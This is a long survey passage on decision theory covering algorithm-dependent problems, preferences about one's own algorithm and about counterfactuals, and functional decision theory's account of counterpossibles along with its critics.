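When the Revenge and the Apology have equal weights, they cancel, and FDT wins because of Newcomb's problem. The author applies the same reasoning to problems that directly reward an algorithm, since each has a mirror image that rewards the rival algorithm.

This improves on excluding unfair problems, because it shows what the exclusion assumes. But symmetric problems need not have equal weights. If the Revenge were much more common than the Apology, so that *r* exceeded *a* by more than 0.999*n*, CDT would do better overall. Whether it is more common is an empirical question about who sets the problems, which is close to Wei Dai's point about the problems agents will actually face.

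The author also requires that agents know which problems they might be in, and a commenter asked why a simulated agent should be so well informed. The reply was that otherwise almost any theory can win. For example, if an agent is told that A pays $10 and B pays nothing when the reverse is true, the winner is "Bad Decision Theory", which does the opposite of whatever CDT recommends. The commenter accepted this but didn't think it justified assuming that agents have accurate beliefs, since an AI in a dangerous environment might not have them.

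Another commenter denied that Newcomb's problem is fair, and held that CDT identifies the best act while FDT identifies the best algorithm to have. If that is right, comparing earnings cannot decide between the theories, because FDT's earnings would measure how good the algorithm is, not whether the act is best.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, use a different test that doesn't need a class of fair problems. They accept that no theory can earn the most in every problem, since a problem can reward the users of another theory. Instead, they ask whether an agent ever loses money when it could have walked away with no loss. In their example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't take, and she is right 75% of the time. Whichever box he buys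 has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he loses 25 cents on average.

A CDT buyer buys one anyway. He holds his beliefs about yesterday's prediction fixed, and since the seller filled at least one of the boxes, he must think at least one has an even or better chance of containing money. That makes it worth at least $1.50 to him. If the seller offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents, he pays, because he knows he would buy a box on Tuesday. He is then certain to lose the 20 cents, which he could have kept by refusing both offers.

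A rule that merely pays people for using some other theory can't produce this kind of loss, because the people who lose out don't choose to give anything up. The causal theorist's best defence is to be unpredictable, perhaps by tossing a coin. But plain CDT never gives him a strict preference for the coin, and the seller can empty the boxes if she sees him use one. The test can show that a theory has a fault, but not that any theory is the best.

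### What a fairness condition doesn't forbid

Problems that reward an algorithm are not a fair test of decision theories, but a rational agent facing one may still consider its own algorithm. Fairness limits which results count as evidence about a theory, not which facts an agent may use. For example, someone comparing decision theories can leave out the problem of the parent with the two boxes, because her results don't show how good her theory is in general. The parent herself can't ignore the problem, because her daughter's life depends causally on which algorithm she uses. Even a causal theorist would tell her to change her algorithm if she could.

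The same is true of problems that reward an agent regardless of what it does. If Omega gave every CDT agent a billion dollars for turning up to Newcomb's problem, a TDT agent would end up poorer than a CDT agent whatever it chose. A commenter on drnickbone's post pointed out that the TDT agent should still take one box and leave with $1,000,000 instead of $1,000.

Preferences about algorithms complicate the definition. Yudkowsky describes a causal agent so proud of its clear thinking that no sum of money would make it act as if its choice controlled the box's contents. It would refuse to turn itself into a one-boxer even before the prediction. He calls this agent trivially consistent and sets it aside to compare agents that care about results rather than how they think.

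For the proud agent, Newcomb's problem is fair only if we measure payoffs in dollars. Two agents who take one box receive the same million dollars however they reasoned. But an outcome includes everything that matters to the agent, and this agent prefers a million won by reasoning it respects to a million won by reasoning it despises. Its utility therefore depends on its algorithm in every problem it faces, even if nobody is predicting it.

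## 2012 to 2017: preferences about one's own algorithm and about what might have been

A decision theory could exclude preferences like the proud agent's. Fallenstein had argued against such exclusions in 2012, in *Why you must maximize expected utility*, which defends von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms as conditions for steering the future in one consistent direction.

The essay imagines someone who owns a genie, meaning an idealised AI. The genie can survey every possible table of instructions for the situations it might meet, and its owner has to write a formula that picks the best table. She needs to know what she may put in the formula, and questions about choices that never come up matter because the formula has to work for whatever options the genie turns out to have.

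### Alice's bonus

Alice runs a team and has decided to give Bob the same bonus as last year, which was already large. Then the head of another division asks if she can recommend anyone for a new project. Bob would love the job and be perfect for it, but Alice can't spare him, so she decides not to recommend him. She feels bad about this and gives him a larger bonus. On reflection, she still thinks the larger bonus is right, simply because she could have recommended him and didn't.

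When Alice could choose only between the two bonuses, she chose the smaller. When she could also recommend Bob, she declined to and chose the larger bonus. Adding an option she rejected therefore reversed her ranking of the other two, much as a missing slice of cake did for Sen's polite guest.

A commenter suspected that Alice was worried about what Bob would think if he found out. Fallenstein stipulated that she would want to pay him more even if nobody ever learned of the email, as one might refuse to steal food from a starving person even if no one would know. The commenter then suggested that Alice had learned something about Bob's value from the email. Fallenstein agreed that she knows something new, and asked how any example could add an option without adding information. The commenter proposed a randomly chosen ice cream menu, where an extra flavour gives the customer no information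 about anything else. This example isolates the effect of the menu, but it loses what made Alice's case interesting, because customers don't feel they owe anything to a flavour they didn't choose.

Fallenstein answers that Alice can care about "anything she damn well likes". A larger bonus after a missed opportunity is a different outcome from a larger bonus without one, and she may prefer one to the other.

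Fallenstein didn't find Alice's preference attractive, and in the comments admitted to being tempted to call it irrational. A parallel with AI counts against calling it that. It seems just as odd to care, for its own sake, about the planning algorithm an AI uses, as long as the plans work. But a person might well mind if an AI had planned her whole life in advance, in detail. A strict ban on preferences about algorithms might even exclude the wish that an AI not run conscious simulations of people while it thinks, and someone who judged preferences by how odd they sound could easily have imposed such a ban.

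### Utility defined over one's own algorithm

The same commenter thought it obviously sensible to care which algorithm your AI runs, and couldn't see why anyone would want to exclude such preferences. Fallenstein replied that the dispute was about terminal preferences, since everybody has an instrumental preference for an algorithm that works. A terminal preference might be just a liking for elegant code, which would never outweigh saving lives. A theorist trying to prove things about self-modifying AI might therefore assume that utility doesn't depend on the algorithm, to keep the mathematics simple. Fallenstein thought the work could conceivably go wrong this way.

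The assumption appears in later proofs. The theorem that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself applies to agents whose payoff depends only on their outward behaviour. Suppose two programs always act alike, but one of them predicts people by simulating them in enough detail to make them suffer. An agent that runs this program and cares about the suffering has a good reason to change itself into the other one, and the theorem doesn't cover such an agent.

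*Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification* looks at preferences about one's own values. In its example, a mother takes her child, an agent that can edit its own mind, out to lunch. She will pay if it makes itself so repulsed by eating animals that it becomes a vegetarian, and she can tell when it is lying. The agent has no special attachment to its taste for meat, so it need only consider the consequences. It compares the total utility of changing with that of staying as it is, and decides it would rather pay for lunch and keep eating meat.

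Other values are terminal preferences about the contents of one's own mind. The post's author, for example, wouldn't want to *want* to kill people, even if God promised to step in before the wish had any outward effect. The author finds such preferences fairly simple to include in a utility function. An edit to the part of the mind that makes edits is a harder case, because one change then affects the next.

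A preference about one's own way of deciding can also defeat itself. Schwarz's *A desire that thwarts decision theory* (2019) considers an agent whose only basic desire is not to maximise expected utility, and who is certain that it has this desire. If some of its options had less than the highest expected utility, choosing one of them would satisfy the desire, and choosing an option with the highest would not. The lower options would then have higher expected utility, which is a contradiction. All its options must therefore have the same expected utility, so whatever the agent does maximises expected utility and its desire is never satisfied.

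The same circularity produces a milder result here than in the case of the woman and the wall. The rule has an answer here, though a useless one, whereas the woman's second desire left it with no consistent answer.

### What the theory still rules out

If Alice may care about anything, one might wonder what use decision theory is to her. Fallenstein's reply begins by defining an outcome as the output of a function. The function's input is a complete description of the world, past, present and future, and its output contains all and only the information that matters to the agent's terminal values.

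Most facts don't affect the output. Alice doesn't care exactly how the atoms in the sun are arranged, or about most details of her AI's code. If two courses of action would always produce the same outcome, she must be indifferent between them. She may care which one she performs, but then the outcomes differ, because her action is itself something that happens in the world.

This requirement becomes useful once an agent has said what it cares about. Suppose a planner wants only to save as many lives as possible. Her ranking of two rescue plans at 12:01 then shouldn't depend on whether she had a chance to choose between them at 11:59. If it does, she has either made a mistake or left something out of her account of what she wants.

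Fallenstein allows Alice to want a larger bonus for Bob if the company could have moved him to the project and decided not to, but she too must test whether this wording captures what she feels. Suppose her deputy had read the email and turned down the request without telling her. By that wording, Bob should still get the larger bonus. If Alice thinks she would owe him nothing, her concern is with her own part in the decision, and she needs a different wording. So she can be wrong about her own preferences, even though the theory doesn't tell her which to have.

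A second, stronger requirement is that Alice be indifferent between actions that give every outcome the same probability. Fallenstein says this is "not at all a mild assumption", although most presentations build it into their definitions without comment. In Fallenstein's example, a parent tosses a coin to decide which of two children gets an old car. The requirement implies that she would be equally happy to ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which of them had behaved better, if she thought the teacher equally likely to name either. If she wouldn't be, she wants something more specific than even chances, and she should say what it is.

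Fallenstein adds that the parent's assignment of a 50% probability to each child is a property of the world, but the chance itself is not. Philosophers who believe in objective chances would disagree and could let the parent care about the chances themselves. But they too would have to explain what is wrong with the teacher.

### Two AIs with the same preferences

Fallenstein puts one restriction on the idea that an agent may prefer "anything she damn well likes". The direction in which she steers the world should depend on features of the world, and "not on additional information about which agent is at the rudder".

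The argument for this uses two AIs with the same preferences and beliefs, one belonging to Alice and the other to Carol. Alice's AI has taken over the stock markets. Carol's has seized the world's nuclear weapons and is guarding them well. Neither wants to blow up the Earth, but only Carol's AI could. If each AI cares whether *it* could have blown up the Earth, their interests conflict despite their identical preferences.

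The comments contain a more concrete version, in which each AI wants above all for the Earth to survive. Beyond that, it wants as many paperclips as possible if it can blow up the Earth within the next month, and as many staples as possible if it can't. Two months later, a freak accident destroys one of the AIs. If Carol's AI survives, it fills the universe with paperclips, and if Alice's survives, it fills the universe with staples.

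The conflict comes from the word "it". The table shows what each AI would make if the condition "could blow up the Earth" referred to something else:

| The condition refers to | Alice's AI makes | Carol's AI makes |
|---|---|---|
| This AI | Staples | Paperclips |
| Alice's AI | Staples | Staples |
| Carol's AI | Paperclips | Paperclips |
| Any AI running this program | Paperclips | Paperclips |

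The commenter pointed out that the first version contains a variable, thisAgent, whose value depends on which AI is running the program. Under that version, the AIs have the same code but different preferences. With the wording in the last row, they would behave like a single agent.

Fallenstein largely agreed. A program whose goal depends on whether it is Alice's AI or Carol's contains a function that returns a direction once you specify who is running it, rather than a direction itself. Alice must therefore remove thisAgent from her wish about the bonus before she gives the formula to her genie. She can replace it with her own name, but the genie will then respond to what *Alice* could have done for Bob and ignore what the genie could have done, and she has to decide whether she wants that.

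Agents with different goals can still follow the same formula when they decide. A reply elsewhere in the discussion imagines a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser who think two situations equally likely. In one, the paperclip maximiser controls the universe and can make either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. In the other, the staple maximiser is in control and can make either 10¹⁰ staples or 10²⁰ paperclips. Each expects half of 10¹⁰ of its own product if both would make their own, but half of 10²⁰, ten billion times as much, if both would make the other's. The reply expects the paperclip maximiser to make staples even after it learns that it is in control, by the same reasoning that leads an agent to pay in counterfactual mugging. Both agents are then following one formula about the world, perhaps a weighted sum of their utilities.

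### Preferences that need the word "I"

The restriction is surprising because many ordinary preferences break it. Two parents in a shipwreck may each want the last place in the lifeboat for their own child. Their preferences match in the same way as the AIs' did and conflict for the same reason, yet few people would call either parent irrational.

The mathematics does not require Fallenstein's restriction either. An agent's utility can be written as u(w, i), where w is the complete world and i is the agent making the choice. The restriction says that u(w, i) must be the same for every i. But i never changes for Carol's AI, so its utility is an ordinary function of w and can satisfy all the axioms by itself. The restriction is necessary only if the two AIs are meant to share one utility function.

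Lewis had argued in 1979 that some attitudes require this extra place for the agent. He described two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, so each lacks knowledge that facts about the world don't provide. Lewis therefore treated belief and desire as attitudes to properties that people ascribe to themselves, such as *living on the tallest mountain*. We can represent such a property as a set of centred worlds, which are possible worlds with one individual marked in each. He thought decision theory would need hardly any change, because centred worlds can replace worlds throughout.

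Lewis's example of the gods shows that an agent needs self-locating beliefs even if its goals obey Fallenstein's restriction. An AI that wants paperclips if Carol's AI holds the weapons can do little to act on that preference until it knows which machine it controls. The restriction allows such beliefs because it applies only to preferences.

Replacing "I" with a name in a preference is harder than it looks in the table. Suppose a man who believes he is Smith is in pain and wants not to be, and we rewrite this as a wish that Smith not be in pain. He then discovers that he is a copy of Smith with all of Smith's memories, and that the real Smith is comfortable. The rewritten wish is already satisfied, but he still wants his own pain to stop.

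Moral philosophers have argued about the same restriction. Thomas Nagel calls a reason agent-relative if its general form has to mention the person who has it, and agent-neutral otherwise. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he defended something close to Fallenstein's view as a requirement of practical reason. He argued that someone who sees himself as one person among many should accept only reasons he can state without referring to himself. By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he had dropped this requirement and accepted that some reasons are agent-relative.

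Sen proposed in the early 1980s that the value of a state of affairs could depend on the evaluator's position in it, so that a person may judge a result worse because she brought it about. Dreier used this idea in 1993 to fit common-sense morality into a theory on which everyone should maximise something. Most people think you should keep your promise even if breaking it would stop two strangers from breaking theirs. This judgment fits a maximising theory if each person ranks worlds in which *she* breaks a promise below worlds in which others do, but not if all broken promises are equally bad, since two would then be worse than one. Everyone can therefore follow the same theory even though each person has a different ranking.

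The restriction has more force when one agent becomes several. Suppose an agent cares only about its own money, and someone is going to copy it tonight. Tomorrow a fair coin will pick one of the two resulting agents, who can give up $10 so that the other receives $100. Tonight the agent thinks itself equally likely to end up in either position, so it values a policy of paying at

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45.

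Tomorrow, the agent the coin picks will know which successor it is. Paying will then cost it $10 and bring it nothing. Tonight's agent would therefore like to remove "I" from its successors' goals, if it can.

The same problem can arise over time, without any copying. If Carol's AI checks every day whether it could blow up the Earth, it will make paperclips until it loses the weapons, then start melting the paperclips down to make staples.

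So the restriction is best understood as a definition of a shared direction. Stating goals without "I" and "now" is also good advice for an agent that will copy itself, rewrite itself or hand its work to a successor, but it doesn't follow that the parents in the shipwreck are irrational. Fallenstein's essay makes the restriction a condition for having any consistent direction, which is too strong if it means that one agent can't have a consistent direction of its own. In the comments, Fallenstein accepted that the best meaning of "same direction" was only a question of definition, but still thought the concept useful.

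### Giving what might have been a place in the theory

Alice's preference also requires a description of the world that includes something that didn't happen, Bob's move to the new project. Fallenstein's function takes a *complete* description, but the essay doesn't explain how that description would include facts about what could have been. In *Counterfactual Desirability* (2015, in print 2017), Bradley and Stefánsson extended Jeffrey's theory to cover preferences about such facts.

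Their main example is a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal rights to it. Bob gets the kidney, so Ann dies. Most people would find this less bad if a fair lottery had chosen Bob than if the hospital had simply given him the kidney. With a lottery, Ann at least had a chance, in the sense that she would have lived if some random event had turned out differently.

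Jeffrey's theory already allows "Bob gets the kidney by lottery" to be worth more than "Bob gets the kidney". Bradley and Stefánsson want this difference to follow from what a lottery is, not just from attaching the label "fair" to the first outcome. A lottery consists of conditionals, such as "Ann gets the kidney if the coin lands heads" and "Bob gets it if the coin lands tails", so the theory has to cover counterfactuals to evaluate one. Jeffrey had tried to add them and failed, and in 1991 he wrote that he expected the problem to be unsolvable.

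In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition is a set of possible worlds. Bradley and Stefánsson replace each world with a list:

⟨w, w₁, …, wₙ⟩

Here w is the actual world, and each wᵢ is the world that would be actual if a certain supposition Sᵢ were true. With a single supposition, that the coin had landed the other way, the lists are pairs, and we can arrange them in a table. These values are only an illustration:

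| | Ann would have got it | Bob would have got it |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets it | 4 | 10 |
| Bob gets it | 10 | 4 |

The rows are facts and the columns are "counterfacts", the paper's term. The agent gives each cell a probability and a value, and Jeffrey's formula gives the desirability of any proposition as the probability-weighted average of the values of its cells. "Ann gets the kidney" covers the whole top row, so its value is between 4 and 10, depending on how the hospital is likely to have decided. Tossing a coin leads to one of the two cells worth 10. Giving the kidney to Ann whatever happens leads to the top left cell, which is worth 4, and giving it to Bob whatever happens is also worth 4. The coin is therefore better than either alternative, although it is never worth more than its best possible outcome.

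Bradley and Stefánsson think their theory improves on Buchak's because the same method also covers the Allais paradox. Buchak's theory doesn't allow a gamble to be worth more than its best prize, so without further changes it can explain caution about money but not why someone would rather hold a lottery for the kidney than give it to either patient.

Bolker's theorem about Jeffrey's theory shows that agents with such preferences can maximise desirability. It applies without a new proof because sets of lists combine by "and", "or" and "not" exactly as sets of worlds do. Its main condition is that "X or Y", when X and Y can't both be true, must rank somewhere between X and Y. An agent can meet this condition even if it cares a great deal about what might have been.

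The theory explains less about fairness than it seems to. Suppose a corrupt official knows that the coin will land heads, and writes the rule "heads for Bob, tails for Ann" so that Bob wins. Ann would still have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails, but she hardly had a fair chance. Fallenstein's example of the kindergarten teacher raises a similar difficulty, since the other child would have got the car had she answered differently. The theory can represent the view that these methods are worse than an honest coin, because the value of a cell may depend on the facts as well as the counterfacts. But then the counterfactual doesn't fully explain why the honest coin is better. Bradley and Stefánsson call their explanation partial and leave the question of why counterfactuals should matter to moral philosophy.

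They also say that their theory doesn't make decision theory trivial, since preferences still have to meet Bolker's conditions. This requirement protects them from the charge that anything goes, though no better than it protects the Humean. The theory allows someone to prefer, for no reason at all, that a stranger would have sneezed if the coin had landed tails, as long as her other preferences fit with this one.

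### What brings expected utility back

Bradley and Stefánsson conclude that rationality doesn't require us to maximise expected utility. They mean expected utility in the sense of Savage or of von Neumann and Morgenstern, where the value of an act is a sum of separate contributions, one from each state:

Des(A) = Σ P(Sᵢ) × Des(Yᵢ | Sᵢ)

Here A is an act that leads to Yᵢ if the state is Sᵢ. They then ask what we would have to add to their theory to recover this formula.

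An obvious candidate is ethical actualism, the view that only the actual world matters. The economist Paul Samuelson relied on it in 1952 to defend the independence condition. Heads and tails can't both come up, he argued, so there is no reason for a choice about one to be "contaminated" by a choice about the other. Bradley and Stefánsson show that this argument conflates two ideas. One is that what didn't happen has no value. The other, separability, is that the value of what would happen on heads doesn't depend on what would happen on tails.

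Bob's mother might accept the second idea without the first. Suppose she counts one point for each side of the coin on which Bob gets the kidney or would have got it. She then values a certain kidney for Bob at 2, a coin toss at 1 and a certain kidney for Ann at 0. Her values for heads and tails add up, so they are separable. But if the coin lands heads and Ann gets the kidney, Bob's mother still prefers it to be true that Bob would have got it on tails.

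Actualism isn't enough by itself either. Bradley and Stefánsson prove that, under one standard assumption about counterfactuals, the formula holds if and only if the agent meets two conditions. The first is a strong form of actualism: given the facts, it makes no difference to desirability what would have happened under a supposition that is false. The second concerns belief. The facts must be probabilistically independent of what would have happened under false suppositions. (The standard assumption is that if a supposition is true, the world that would be actual under it is the one that is actual.)

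The condition on belief is very hard to accept. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and you open the left one. The chance that you find it empty is one half, and so is the chance that you would have won by opening the right one. Both are true half the time, because an empty left box means that the prize is in the right one. If they were independent, both would be true only a quarter of the time. Someone who believes that they are dependent therefore violates the condition, even though she is plainly reasoning well.

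The paper proves a second version of the result, which replaces the strong form of actualism with separability and a weaker form of actualism. This version still needs a condition on belief, namely that the truth of a supposition has no bearing on what would happen under it. Separability also implies that counterfacts under incompatible suppositions are independent of one another, which the example of the two boxes also rules out.

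A defender of Savage might answer that his theory was meant for outcomes described in full detail, while Bradley and Stefánsson apply the formula to outcomes described in any way. They call this objection half true. Limiting the formula to fully detailed outcomes limits their results in the same way, but the formula still needs the independence conditions in the remaining cases. If a defender gave up those cases too, the theory wouldn't apply to Allais's lotteries or the hospital example, where people most wanted to use it.

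This argument works against the claim that Savage's theory is the general theory of rational choice. It is weaker against Fallenstein, who requires only that an action's value be the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities given the action. If a complete description of the world includes what would have happened, that average equals the desirability that Bradley and Stefánsson calculate. The two theories differ mostly over lotteries that no action could produce, because only Fallenstein's axioms require preferences about them.

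Their theory offers another reason to pay in counterfactual mugging, besides caring about an unreal branch or following a profitable policy. If the coin lands tails, a person might be willing to pay $100 to make it true, in the actual world, that heads would have made her rich. Few people would pay that much to make this true, but the preference is consistent.

### Is there a fact about what would have happened?

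Stefánsson (2015) applied the theory to the fair distribution of chances. This is a form of what he calls modal consequentialism, the view that the value of an actual outcome often depends on what could have been. In *Desirability of Conditionals*, Stefánsson (2016) argued that one can't reduce the desirability of a counterfactual to the desirability of factual propositions. If he is right, we can't always restate a preference about what might have been as one about regret, reputation or some other actual fact. In his thesis, *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation*, he also argued that the most common rivals to Jeffrey's theory can't be extended in the same way.

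In *Contra Counterfactism*, Hájek argues against the view that if I were to toss a coin 1,000 times, there is a particular number of heads I would get. He attributes this view to Bradley, Stefánsson and several others, because they hold that for any supposition there is one world that would have been actual. The lists in *Counterfactual Desirability* seem to need this assumption, since each has exactly one place for the world under each supposition. Many people will agree with Hájek that nothing in the world settles how an untossed coin would have landed.

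The objection is less serious for the hospital case, where we suppose that the coin landed tails and the rules of the lottery determine who would then have got the kidney. It is more serious for a gambler who wishes she had chosen a different gamble, because there may be no fact about whether she would have won. Bradley and Stefánsson say that only the simple version of their model makes the assumption, and that a more general version drops it.

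What a deterministic program would return on an input it never received is a mathematical fact about its code, so an agent can care about that fact without relying on unreal coin tosses. It is harder to establish what would have happened if the program had returned something else on the input it *did* receive. Bradley and Stefánsson's theory takes an agent's probabilities for such conditionals as given and gives little guidance on where they should come from. Consider a woman who takes both of Newcomb's boxes, finds $1,000 and wonders how much to regret it. She has missed $999,000 if the other box would have been full had she taken only that one, but she has nothing to regret if it would still have been empty. The theory can represent her regret in either case, but her preferences don't determine which of the two conditionals is true.

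## From 2015: supposing that one's own algorithm had chosen otherwise

If the chooser in Newcomb's problem is a program, it is harder to say what regret would be about. When a deterministic program returns "two boxes" on some input, that output is a mathematical fact, so supposing that the same program returned "one box" on the same input means supposing a contradiction. Such a supposition is a logical counterfactual. Philosophers call a conditional that begins with an impossible supposition a counterpossible.

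Soares and Fallenstein use an example from computer science in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. Most computer scientists believe that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check, and internet encryption relies on this. We can imagine how encryption would fail if the belief were false, and that account would still seem right after someone had proved the belief true. But in standard logic anything follows from a falsehood, so "encryption would fail" and "encryption would be perfect" would both follow. If only one is correct, something besides deduction must make the difference.

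### The same preferences with two different answers

Decision theory can't avoid the issue by referring to what the agent wants. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that follows CDT and is about to be copied and then play the prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the program can rewrite itself before the copying, CDT recommends that it make itself cooperate, because this would cause both later programs to cooperate. If it misses that chance and gets another after the copying, CDT recommends leaving the code alone, because a change in one copy wouldn't cause a change in the other.

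The program has the same preferences at both times, but different things count as depending on its choice. Soares and Fallenstein therefore say that expected utility has a definite maximum only once we add a method for constructing counterfactuals. They call the preferences and the method together an optimization target.

A CDT agent that can rewrite itself fixes its own method only in part, because it ignores links between its choices and existing copies of its code. Suppose a researcher has the agent's original source code and can release a virus that costs each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent would pay. Before he decides, the agent can modify itself to refuse, and the researcher can work out from the original code whether it will do so. An agent that expects the original code to reach the same conclusion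 as it does will make the change, and the researcher will leave it alone. The CDT agent treats the original code's behaviour as settled. If it is certain that the original code would not make the change, it would even pay $49 million to stop anyone from making the change for it.

### What EDT, CDT and FDT hold fixed

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose the best output for the mathematical function one's decision computes. Yudkowsky and Soares write it in the same form as its rivals. In each theory the agent picks the act *a* with the highest expected value V:

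EDT: E(V | act = *a*, observations = *x*)

CDT: E(V | do(act = *a*), observations = *x*)

FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*))

P stands for the agent's probabilities and G for a diagram of what depends on what. The bar means ordinary conditioning. The "do" operation, devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, follows the arrows in the diagram to update everything downstream, and leaves the rest unchanged. CDT applies "do" to the physical act, while FDT applies it to the output of the agent's decision procedure, so FDT's diagram needs arrows for logical as well as causal dependence.

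Yudkowsky and Soares's twin prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Lewis's version, in which a player gets $1,000 for defecting and $1,000,000 if the other player cooperates. Let *q* be the agent's probability that her twin cooperates.

| | What changes with the supposed choice | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Her own act and its effects | $1,000,000*q* | $1,000,000*q* + $1,000 |
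| EDT | Everything her act is evidence about | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| FDT | The output of the shared function and whatever depends on it | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

CDT holds the twin's act fixed, while EDT and FDT let it vary. But EDT and FDT disagree about the smoking lesion and the letter about termites. In both cases the act is evidence of something bad that doesn't depend on the agent's decision function, so a follower of FDT smokes in the first and refuses to pay the letter's author in the second.

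Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation that matters subjunctive dependence, and say that two physical systems subjunctively depend on a function if both compute it. Ordinary causation is a special case. For example, a scribe who copies down a calculator's answers would write something different if the calculator showed something different. But if that calculator and another one both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other.

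The formulas also treat observations differently. EDT and CDT condition on *x*, while in FDT a new observation changes which output the agent supposes to be different. This matters if both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, puts the million in only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent does see both full. CDT and EDT then favour taking both boxes. A follower of FDT asks which output for "both full" does best, and counts the cases in which that output would have led to an empty box. If she would take both boxes on finding the second one empty, the figures are:

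One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010

Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

So she leaves the $1,000 behind, even though she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this problem has the same structure as Parfit's stranded traveller, who should pay his rescuer after the rescue if he wants to be rescued at all. Many people would pay the rescuer but take both boxes, which suggests that intuitions about these cases depend heavily on how the story is told.

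### Where does the diagram come from?

All this takes the diagram G as given. Yudkowsky and Soares first imagine an operation that makes any logical sentence true and works out the consequences, but they can't define one. They admit that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks an account of counterpossibles. Pearl explained how to infer causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for diagrams that include logical dependence.

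Soares and Fallenstein's shorter paper shows why this is difficult. To draw the arrows for the twin dilemma, an agent has to recognise its own algorithm in another machine, where it may be written in an unfamiliar programming language or deliberately disguised. If the opponent instead does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, the diagram needs one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness. Worse, some algorithms never refer to the agent's but still correlate with it, such as that of a person using a rough model of how the agent thinks. We don't know how changing the output of the agent's algorithm should affect these correlated algorithms.

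Searching for proofs requires no diagram, but Soares and Fallenstein show that this method can go wrong when we use it to evaluate somebody else's options. For example, a program might always return "low", for a payoff of 1, when it could have returned "medium" for 2 or "high" for 3. We can prove that it doesn't return "medium", so we can also prove that if it returned "medium", it would get 3. A search that tests "medium" before "high" will therefore pick "medium" as the best option. An agent that evaluates its own options by this method avoids the error, for reasons connected with the chicken rule. One can also question whether a program that can only return "low" has options at all, any more than a rock with "low" written on it does.

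Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he later published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He objects that we have no good model for supposing impossible propositions. When mathematicians suppose that there is a largest prime number, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, which is how they prove there isn't one. If FDT's suppositions worked the same way, supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes would imply that the second box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

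A second problem is that the agent must stay certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that elementary arithmetic rules out, so its probabilities break the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is also certain. Schwarz's third worry is about how far the supposition spreads. If we suppose that FDT had recommended a different act in this problem, may we hold fixed what it recommends in a different problem? If not, the agent might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem.

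Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An agent also only needs to work out how other people's predictions would change if its own algorithm had a different output, and humans already do this tolerably well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which can be useful without describing a possible world.

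The comparison with mathematicians is limited because they don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, whereas an agent that follows FDT is almost certain that it will take one box and still has to ask what would happen if its algorithm returned two. The scratch-paper reply is better, because an agent can get by with rough notes, but it gives no way to determine which notes are correct. A later essay, *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, tries to distinguish harmless impossible worlds from those in which a contradiction has spread, but accepts that FDT still has no axiomatic system in which to test whether one has spread.

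Yudkowsky and Soares argue, as Yudkowsky had earlier in defence of TDT, that causal theorists also imagine impossible things, because they change the agent's act without changing the function that produces it. Schwarz denies this, saying that a causal theorist who considers taking one box also imagines that the decision function returns "one box". That is a fair description of Lewis's theory and others like it, which do not refer to the agent's function. But if the agent is a known deterministic program, the causal theorist must also explain how it came to return something other than its actual output.

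### Which systems compute the same function?

The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) raises a different objection in *A critique of functional decision theory*. He argues that FDT is deeply indeterminate because there may be no fact about which function a physical process computes. Suppose a foreign calculator is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign where ours shows none, and none where ours shows one. It computes a different function if the sign means the same in both countries, but the same function in different notation if the foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers. Nothing inside the machines settles which description is correct. FDT seems to need an answer, because what varies with the agent's choice depends on whether two systems are instances of the same function.

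One reply is that an agent needs to know only how two outputs are related, not whether they come from the same function. On either reading of the minus sign, anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows. The proof-searching agents of 2010 already worked this way, though proof search has its own problems. This reply handles the calculator example fairly well, but it doesn't help when the link is only probable, as when a person predicts what a colleague will do from long acquaintance.

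*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* also objects that FDT doesn't recommend taking only one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor may be right 99% of the time without modelling anyone's reasoning. She might have noticed, for example, that people with small handwriting usually take one box. Her prediction then resembles the smoking lesion, because it correlates with the choice but doesn't depend on the chooser's decision function. Followers of FDT who know how this predictor works take both boxes, and those with large handwriting will usually find the opaque box empty. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this result, since their theory was meant to separate predictors from lesions. But the result weakens the argument that one-boxers are rational because they end up rich.

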